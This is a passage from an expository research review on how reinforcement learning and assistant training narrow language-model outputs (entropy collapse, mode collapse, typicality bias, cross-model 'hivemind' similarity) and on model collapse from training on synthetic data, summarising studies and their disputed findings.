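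In practice the covariance stays mostly positive, since a competent model tends to give its highest probabilities to answers that score well. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families without any measure to protect entropy. Entropy fell by 73 per cent in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, by which time the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gains. Researchers call this entropy collapse. The team also fitted the curve R = −a·e^H + b, which relates test score, R, to entropy, H. Because e^H can't fall below 1, the score can't rise above b − a, so a model whose entropy reaches zero should stop improving.

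Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the covariance formula on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, using six training methods. Between one saved copy of a model and the next, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases. It also explained 94 per cent of the variation in the size of the change, with a typical error of about 13 per cent. These results strongly support the link between logits and entropy, but give weaker support to the rest of the explanation, because the predictions started from the changes in the logits and so didn't test why the rewards had produced those changes.

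The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy. One method, GTPO, pushed entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-weight model it trained solved 71 per cent of the problems on a mathematics test, about as many as one trained with the more common method GRPO. The six methods' final scores didn't rank in the same order as their entropies. The curve may describe one kind of training run well without holding for all of them.

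The collapse comes from clipping as well as from rewards. GRPO and its relative PPO both clip, or limit, how far one update can change a token's probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it, so developers can adjust the two limits to slow the collapse.

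Cui and colleagues proposed a more targeted remedy, Clip-Cov, which blocks the update for a tiny share of tokens with very high covariance. A second method, KL-Cov, penalises changes to such tokens. According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running the methods, the two beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 per cent on a 7-billion-weight model and 6.4 per cent on a 32-billion-weight one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes a Clip-Cov run in which entropy settled into a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64. But Clip-Cov doesn't guarantee stable training. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell from 61 per cent to almost zero within 400 steps, as answers grew until they hit the length limit.

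Too much entropy is also a problem. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which the samples become so random that the scores carry little useful information.

### One format takes over

Most studies of reinforcement learning start from models whose original training data is secret, so it is hard to tell what the reinforcement learning amplified. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models with 150 million and 1 billion weights from scratch. The training text combined general mathematical material with sets of solved problems, and each set had a recognisable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that always have the same name. OpenMathInstruct1 solutions also use code, but between special tags. OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are written in ordinary language.

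The team then trained the models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The score did not depend on the format. Even so, within the first pass through the problems, a small model trained on all three sets was using the TinyGSM format almost exclusively. Its accuracy also rose fastest during this period.

The format that came to dominate wasn't always the one the model had used most at the start. In one run, the small model began with 62 per cent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format, but TinyGSM became dominant. In another run, the original training text contained twice as much OpenMathInstruct1. The model started with a similar split, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant. Accuracy fell towards the end of this run,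 and the final model was less accurate than the one from the first run.

Model size also affected the outcome. With all three sets in the mix, the larger model moved towards ordinary language, even though this had been its least common format and was initially less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to solve problems in words. If so, the outcome depends on how much a format's accuracy can improve during training, as well as on its initial frequency and accuracy.

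Outputs also narrowed within the winning format. A model trained only on TinyGSM at first used a mixture of quotation marks around the comment that opens each solution, then settled on one kind, although the choice can't affect the answer. This narrowing resembles the competition between two correct answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that the same mechanism caused it.

### More accurate on the first try, less successful in 64

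In the run with all three sets, the small model's single-attempt accuracy rose, but its pass@64 fell slightly by the end. Pass@64 is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^64.

A model might solve each of two problems on 10 per cent of attempts. Given 64 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve both. After training, it might always solve the first problem but never the second, because the method that could solve the second has become too rare to appear. Its average accuracy would have risen from 10 to 50 per cent, but its pass@64 (the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts) would have fallen from nearly 100 per cent to 50.

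Developers can limit this narrowing with a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. When Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty's strength, β, from 0.001 to 0.01, the model still gave some ordinary-language answers alongside TinyGSM-style ones. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those at 0.001.

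A calculation suggests why such a weak penalty does so little. With a KL penalty, the ideal probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(R/β), where R is its score. Two answers with equal scores therefore keep their original ratio. But suppose one format is right 5 percentage points more often than another, and training can change only how often the model uses each format. If the model starts out using both equally, the ideal ratio is 1.6 to 1 at a β of 0.1, about 150 to 1 at 0.01, and about 5 × 10^21 to 1 at 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' training also rescaled the rewards, so these ratios don't apply directly to their runs.

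The training method matters as well. GRPO also drove the models to one format, but less steadily, and the stronger penalty didn't preserve a second format. A third method, expert iteration, collects the model's correct answers and trains on them, starting from the original model each round, so changes in the weights don't accumulate. This may be why it had produced only a mild shift towards one format after three rounds. But its accuracy was lower, at below 45 per cent on one model that reached 60 per cent with PPO.

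*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make many slightly altered copies of a model, score them all, and shift the weights towards the better copies. After training on GSM8K with GRPO, models scored below the original model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised both measures on average, though they improved single-attempt accuracy less than GRPO did. The two methods used the same kind of score, so rewarding correct answers doesn't inevitably reduce success over many attempts.

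### Choosing a method to suit the problem

A format can also spread because it works better on the problems in the training set. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles in which arbitrary labels replaced the numbers. In one type, the model had to apply a series of operations to a given number. In the other, it was given the result and had to recover the starting number. Working forwards suits the first type and working backwards suits the second, although either method can solve both.

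The researchers first taught three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve puzzles by working only forwards, only backwards, or either way at random. All three got about 80 per cent of short puzzles right. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forward-only model levelled off at around 60 per cent and the backward-only model at around 50 per cent, while the model trained on both methods reached at least 95 per cent. It had learned to choose the right method for each type of puzzle.

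When 90 per cent of the training puzzles were of the first type, the model worked forwards in about 90 per cent of its answers. Both methods remained available, and the model used each where it was needed, although the totals alone would suggest that training had amplified one and suppressed the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore see amplification as a by-product of selection. This account fits less well with the run in which Zhao and colleagues' model settled on its less accurate format. In both studies, reinforcement learning strengthened methods that the models already had, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new ones emerge.

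Narrowing is the intended result when it removes wrong answers. A model that always gives the right answer to a sum has zero entropy over its final answers, and more variety would only add errors. In the three-answer example, removing only the wrong answer would reduce entropy from 1.03 to 0.66 nats. Any further fall would make one of the two correct answers less likely.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They looked at questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. In all 12 trained models, the wrong answers to these questions had higher average entropy per token than the right ones, and the difference was clear in ten. Much of the uncertainty that training could remove was therefore in failed attempts. But the trained models also lost some correct solution methods, and the effective number of different ones fell by between 0.1 and 16 per cent, depending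 on the model. The 3-billion-weight model that lost the most also had the lowest pass@64, at 86 per cent compared with 93 per cent before training. Each training method was run only once, so this link is only suggestive.

Losing a method matters little if a user asks once and wants the most reliable answer. It matters more when a program can generate many attempts and check each one, or when a later round of training depends on occasional successes at hard problems. For a request like "tell me a joke", where many answers would do, favouring one reduces variety with no benefit.

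### Why raters reward the familiar

That loss is called mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few of the acceptable answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this preference, a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to favour typical answers even when unusual ones are just as good.

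To measure this typicality bias, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers then checked whether the answer that an untrained-for-chat "base" model found more probable also got a higher rating for helpfulness. They modelled the rating as

r = r_true + α·log p_base,

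plus noise, where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and p_base its probability under the base model. A positive α means that raters favour typical text. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Equal correctness doesn't mean equal quality, however. A more predictable answer may also be clearer or better organised, so α could include some features that raters were right to reward.

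With this rating and a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal probabilities of equally useful answers are proportional to p_base raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. For example, if three equally good jokes start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a γ of 3 changes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to a third. Even a perfect training method would narrow the model, because the preference for the common answer is part of the score.

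Models also narrow when developers train them on example answers without any ratings, so raters can't be the whole explanation. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data.

### Models that know the odds but can't roll the dice

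In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 per cent of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. When they asked it to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent, it answered A every time. Yet when they asked it to describe that distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30 per cent.

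On some of these tasks, the top token's logit was 14 higher than the next one's, a gap too large to fix by raising the temperature. A 70/30 split between the two tokens would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allowed a maximum of 2.

Jang and colleagues then tracked the problem through the training of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have released every training stage. They measured the distance between the requested distribution and the model's answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checked answers. Additional training on ordinary text and code didn't increase the distance in a Qwen model. When the researchers added a fraction of the weight changes from instruction training to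 a base model, larger fractions produced larger errors, which is good evidence that those changes cause the problem.

Other studies disagree about which training stage does the most harm. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites one that found the loss mainly in preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites another in which it varied between model families.

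This narrowing matters for researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people and asked it the same opinion questions 50 times. For 57 per cent of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer every time. When they instead asked it once to estimate how the public would answer, the error against real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.22.

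### Getting the variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalised sampling, that uses this ability to describe a distribution. The prompt asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. The method needs no training and works with closed models.

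Much of the benefit of verbalised sampling may come from producing a list rather than from stating probabilities, since the earlier items are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalised sampling with asking for all the possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 94 per cent.

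Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes another prompt, which has the model write a random string and use that string to calculate its choice. Sakana AI reports that this brought reasoning models close to true random sampling. Jang and colleagues had little success when they asked GPT-4o to follow a step-by-step sampling procedure, because the "random" number it started with was already biased. A long string may spread that bias over many characters, and reasoning models may be better at the calculation.

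Further training can change the probabilities themselves. Skobelev and colleagues compared how often two of a model's answers to the same question matched with how often two people's answers did. On three large surveys, three of the four models tested typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough training on real survey responses, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and training reduced their variety towards the human level. Training on examples can therefore increase or reduce a model's variety as needed, but it requires enough data from the population the model is supposed to match.

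Reinforcement learning can also work against its usual tendency if the score falls as an answer becomes more common. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, gave each sampled answer a reward of

2 × (target probability − share of the other samples with the same answer).

In a 70/30 choice between A and B, if all the other samples are A, another A earns −0.6 and a B earns +0.6. This is negative feedback, since an answer loses reward once it becomes too frequent. When asked to simulate a coin that should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 68 per cent. Training reduced that to 4 per cent, which is still eight times the target.

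A joke or a story has no target probability, so the score has to balance variety against quality in some other way. Without a quality requirement, nonsense would score well because it rarely repeats. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes two methods that balance variety and quality. DivPO favours rare answers among those that already rate highly, and CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise to the reward for usefulness.

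## How alike the outputs of different models are, and why

A model's answers can be repetitive without resembling those of other models. Asked for a random number, for example, GPT-4o most often gives 42. A user could get more variety by switching models if each tended to give a different number, but switching would make little difference if they all tended to give 42. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers to a prompt both with each other and with other models' answers.

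### How embeddings measure similarity

For answers longer than a word or two, researchers usually compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that Ko and Geiping used to compare the endings of debates. The standard score is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u|·|v|),

where u and v are the embeddings of two answers. The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the size of the numbers. A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. The score for a whole set of answers is the average over all the pairs in it.

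Quite different sets of answers can have the same average similarity. Suppose two answers with the same idea typically score 0.85 and two with different ideas score 0.70. If 80 per cent of the answers compare time to a river and the rest compare it to a thief, 68 per cent of pairs share an idea and the average is about 0.80. The average could also be 0.80 if every answer loosely paraphrased the river comparison.

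### The artificial hivemind

The best-known study is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times. For 79 per cent of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity to one another above 0.8. Answers to unrelated questions scored 0.1 to 0.2.

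Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when describing iPhone cases. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, but they come from the same company, so this is weak evidence about independently developed models.

The study's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. When the team plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional chart, they saw two clusters. Answers in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

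Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety by adjusting which tokens can be chosen according to the model's confidence. Even at a temperature of 2, 61 per cent of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8 for similarity. The team concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

### One dominant image and a long tail

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, published by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues in September 2026, challenged several of these results. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. These figures total more than 100 per cent because some answers gave several metaphors.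 Many other images appeared only a few times.

The original responses, which Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models, didn't form two clusters either. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the metaphors about time and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. A two-dimensional chart can hide this kind of detail. Two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data.

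Even after this correction, the answers are much alike. Among the 617 newer answers that offered a single metaphor, 85 per cent used a river. The effective number of images, which is e raised to the power of the entropy, was 1.86; two equally common images would give 2. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so models' answers on other subjects are probably less alike.

A second objection is that the baseline compares answers to unrelated questions, which differ in subject and vocabulary, so almost any two sensible answers to the same question will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, depending on whether Claude or a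 clustering program had grouped the answers by idea.

The 61 per cent in the min-p test is still two to three times as high as this stricter baseline. But that figure is for pairs from the same model, so it doesn't show how much different models converge. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average, which is also hard to interpret. The number would be one if every model had its own distinct answers, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

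Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the conclusion about training. Min-p may have failed because it doesn't increase variety in the first place, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test any changes to training. Prompts that asked for startling imagery, or for something other than the obvious metaphor, did reduce the most common idea's share of the answers that could be categorised, from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

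Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate reply. A revised version of their paper has slightly milder wording in places, but its main text doesn't mention the critique.

### Are models more alike than people?

The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a preference for it might reflect how people write. The original study had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from participants for three prompts but discarded them because they suspected most participants had used a language model.

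*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared volunteers' answers with 50 answers from each of 23 open models, using 390 prompts in 13 languages. The volunteers' answers came from an existing collection, with about three people answering each prompt. The table combines these results with the two baselines above. Both teams used the same embedding model but different prompts, so small differences between their figures don't mean much.

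| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models, different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Models, same prompt, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people, same prompt | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Two different models, same prompt | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| One model twice, same prompt | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The fairest comparison is between two different models and two people, where the gap is only 0.09. Models wrote about four times as much as people, which may explain part of that gap. When the team cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers barely changed, but they didn't run this check on pairs of different models. Switching models also gave more variety than asking the same model again.

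Answers from two different models were more alike than answers from two people in every language except Basque. The gap in similarity between a model's own repeated answers and people's answers was larger in languages that the model translated into well. Some of the variety in other languages came from incoherent text, which the smallest models wrote in Japanese and Basque. But the link with translation quality remained after the team excluded cases with a lot of text in the wrong language.

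One-word answers avoid the problems of embeddings because two answers either match or don't. Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (October 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time when asked for a tree, and "hammer" 95 per cent of the time when asked for a tool. When asked simply to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers, and in the median category the most common word made up 58 per cent.

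Psychologists had asked people to name examples in 20 of the same categories. On average, the most common answer made up 36 per cent of people's first responses, compared with 69 per cent of the models' answers. Only 31 per cent of people, for instance, named oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Countries were an exception because the people were American students, and 66 per cent of them named the United States. The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, around 2004. A more varied group of people would probably have agreed even less.

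Models that avoided the favourite often agreed on a second choice. Mustard, for example, made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Only 14 of the 96 categories had a favourite that was also the most common of the answers in general text. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in general-text frequency among the 122 words that the models picked.

### Similar ideas in different forms

Neither embeddings nor one-word answers capture how a reply is written. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. For each measure they calculated

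N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

where each D is an average distance between two answers. D_random is for pairs drawn from all prompts and models, D_between is for different models answering the same prompt, and D_within is for one model answering it twice. When N is 1, another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model. When N is 0, it is no closer than a random answer.

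The three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101 with embeddings, so N was 0.91. N was only 0.34 with BLEU, which measures shared sequences of words, and about 0.1 for the way replies open and close. Different models therefore tend to express similar content in their own words, and each has its own habits of greeting the user or offering more help.

Even as a measure of content, embeddings are imprecise. When people rated how close in meaning 90 pairs of answers were, their ratings correlated with embedding similarity at 0.42. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.61. Ratings of similarity in form had no clear link with embedding similarity.

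### Where the shared answers come from

Training on scored answers can strengthen a model's preference for answers it already favours, partly because of raters' typicality bias. But this alone doesn't explain why different models favour the same answers. In August 2026, Fortier, Chen and West argued in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that these preferences come from the base model, which developers then train to act as an assistant.

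Researchers measured how similar a model's answers were to each other at different stages of training in two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. On most of the 100 questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, a model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after training on example answers alone. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised the averages only modestly.

The team then trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught it the format. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics or used the images the team was looking for, but the model still favoured one image for four of the five topics.

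To test whether the examples could change this preference, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic. The added image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the answers when it was the model's existing favourite, but in only 1 to 12 per cent when it was the sixth most common. A single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

Fortier and colleagues' results show that a few examples have much more influence when they match what the model already tends to produce. But the model also learned a food metaphor for time after five to seven copies, so they go too far in concluding that this kind of training can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one.

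Prompts alone also made base models converge. When the text began "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama completed it with a wide range of images. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before that phrase, 87 per cent of Llama's metaphors used a river. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 instead used a thief, in 85 and 76 per cent of cases respectively.

The greeting makes the text resemble a chatbot's reply, and these base models may have learned from web pages that contained such replies. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have seen more of this material, because it needed less prompting to converge, but they didn't examine the training text. So even a preference that exists before assistant training could come partly from earlier models' output.

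Parikh also tested open models after each stage. The table shows how often their one-word answers matched the favourite of the 105 models.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| Example answers | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| Preference training | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

The largest increase came from training on example answers, but part of it came from base models learning to answer the question at all. To separate the two effects, Parikh looked at the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance, and training on example answers didn't raise that share.

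The pattern was different for "serendipity". The larger OLMo base model never produced the word in 199 attempts, but after training on example answers it produced it 14 per cent of the time, though only 395 of the 2.15 million examples contained it. Preference training then reduced the word's share to 7 per cent, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2 per cent.

Later training can also make a model less typical. DeepSeek v3.2 descends from v3-0324 without a new base model, yet its one-word answers were on average about a third as likely as v3-0324's to match other models' answers. Most of this difference arose because v3.2 gave more varied answers, and the difference shrank under greedy decoding.

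Which training stage makes models more alike depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues found that in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the embedding distance between models fell from 0.25 after training on example answers to 0.17 after preference training, while differences in their opening and closing phrases grew. They also cite Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, who found that the stage at which variety falls depends on the training data and methods. Much of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from OLMo and Tülu, both developed by the same institute, so it may not apply to models from other developers.

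### Elias and the lighthouse

Different models favour the same stock elements in their stories, and this shared preference is hard to trace to particular data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used simple requests for a story to collect 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. Eleven words accounted for much of the sameness, and at least one of them appeared in 88 per cent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 per cent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 per cent. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of recent English novels.

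*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* attributes this pattern to the 3,053 stories in OLMo 3's public later training data that contain at least one of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno make a more limited claim. The 11 words include "baker", "mayor" and "librarian", so many of the 3,053 stories may have nothing to do with Elias or a lighthouse. The 3,053 stories are also only 3.8 per cent of the 78,958 stories in those data, far too few to explain the pattern by frequency alone.

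The share of stories with these words rose with each stage, from 3 per cent in the example answers to 8 per cent in the preference data and 11 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which leaves harmless subjects such as lighthouse keepers. They haven't tested this explanation, and it wouldn't establish why the Claude, Gemini and GPT models write similar stories, because their training data are secret.

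### Similarity without a feedback loop

Models can become more alike even if none of them ever receives another's output. In the previous section, training changed the probabilities of three equally good jokes from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Suppose two companies have separate models that both start with the first set of probabilities, perhaps because they learned from the same websites. If each company's training then strengthens its own model's preferences in this way, the chance that the two models tell the same joke, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, rises from 38 to 64 per cent.

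The same training can also make models less alike. If the second model had been most likely to give the second joke, with its first two probabilities swapped, the chance of a match would have fallen from 34 to 27 per cent. Llama's river and Qwen's thief are a real example of models whose most common answers differ. Measuring repetition within one model therefore can't show whether different models are converging.

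Copying between models doesn't necessarily create a feedback loop. If one company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model, the two models may become more alike, but output has passed in only one direction. It becomes a loop if the new model's answers later enter the training data of the competitor's next model. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible reasons for the similarities they found, but didn't test either.

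If a feedback loop were steadily making models more alike, their outputs should become more similar with each generation, but the evidence for this is mixed. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models released between 2024 and 2026. Embedding distances between different models fell by 10 per cent, but sentence-level distances in meaning rose by almost 10 per cent. Different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that clearly changed, while answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed.

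Parikh found that one-word answers from GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional over successive releases, while several of the newest Claude models moved away from the common answers. Even a consistent trend wouldn't be enough to identify the cause, because developers may also have adopted similar data and training methods. A direct test would be to train pairs of models the same way on text with and without earlier models' output, and measure whether that output made them more alike.

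## Training new models on the output of old ones

Training on text from earlier models may make new models alike, and it may also cause model collapse. Most researchers study collapse in a closed loop. They train a model, use it to generate a data set, train the next model on that data set, and repeat, counting each round as one generation.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the models lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

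### Where the errors come from

The main source of error is that every data set is finite. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and each generation writes 1,000 words for the next. The chance that the word is missing from the first synthetic data set is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If each model copies the frequencies it observes, a missing word never returns. Eventually only one word remains, and each word's chance of being that word equals its original share of the text.

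Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred 1,000 times should therefore last about 100 times as long as one that occurred 10 times.

A model can also be too limited to represent its data. If the values form two separate peaks and the model can only produce a single bell curve, it will generate many values in the gap between the peaks, however much data it has. On its own, this error arises only in the first generation, because the next model can reproduce a single bell curve exactly. Training can add further errors, since it may settle on poor weights even when better ones exist. These errors can compound because each generation trains on the previous one's mistakes.

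### The shrinking bell curve

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each generation draws M numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the observed numbers as probable as possible, sets the new variance to

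(1/M) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the mean of the sample. This is too low on average, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The expected variance after n generations is the original variance times

(1 − 1/M)ⁿ.

With M = 100 numbers per generation, each generation keeps 99 per cent of the previous generation's expected variance, so about 37 per cent remains after 100 generations. With a million numbers per generation, 100 generations would remove only 0.01 per cent.

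The usual correction, dividing by M − 1 instead of M, keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability one. The average stays constant only because a few runs with very large variances offset many runs with small ones. With M = 100, the median run keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13 per cent without it.

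The mean drifts too. Each sample's mean is slightly off, and the next generation carries over the whole error and adds its own. In the first section's terms, the gain is exactly one, so the loop accumulates errors without damping or amplifying them.

### The first experiments

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image generators. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes their three training loops. One used only synthetic images, another added synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones, and the third added new real images in every generation. The team used precision to measure image quality and recall to measure variety. They concluded that quality or variety keeps falling unless each generation includes enough fresh real data, and that the damage is clear after a few generations. They named the condition Model Autophagy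 Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

Shumailov and colleagues tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next generation on these continuations.

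Without any of the original text, later generations performed worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. With a random 10 per cent of the original text kept in each generation, the loss was minor. But those models also trained for twice as long, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a passage on church architecture, while the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but also more text that it would almost never have produced. The models were therefore accumulating errors as well as losing variety.

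The way the models generated text probably sped up the loss. The team used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, so each data set left out unlikely text from the start. Many outputs also contained repeated phrases. To check whether repetition caused the collapse, the team penalised repeated text during generation. Perplexity was twice as high as in the original experiment, and the models collapsed at least as readily.

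### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing real data

In most of these early experiments, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is more realistic to assume data accumulates. Old web pages don't disappear when a chatbot writes new ones, and training sets have grown. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

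They compared the two arrangements in a linear model, which predicts a number from d inputs by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. Each generation estimates the weights from T examples, then labels the next T examples with its own predictions plus random noise of variance σ². If each new batch replaces the last, the expected error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n,

a result that Gerstgrasser and colleagues take from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. If every batch stays in the training set alongside the original data, the expected error is

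σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

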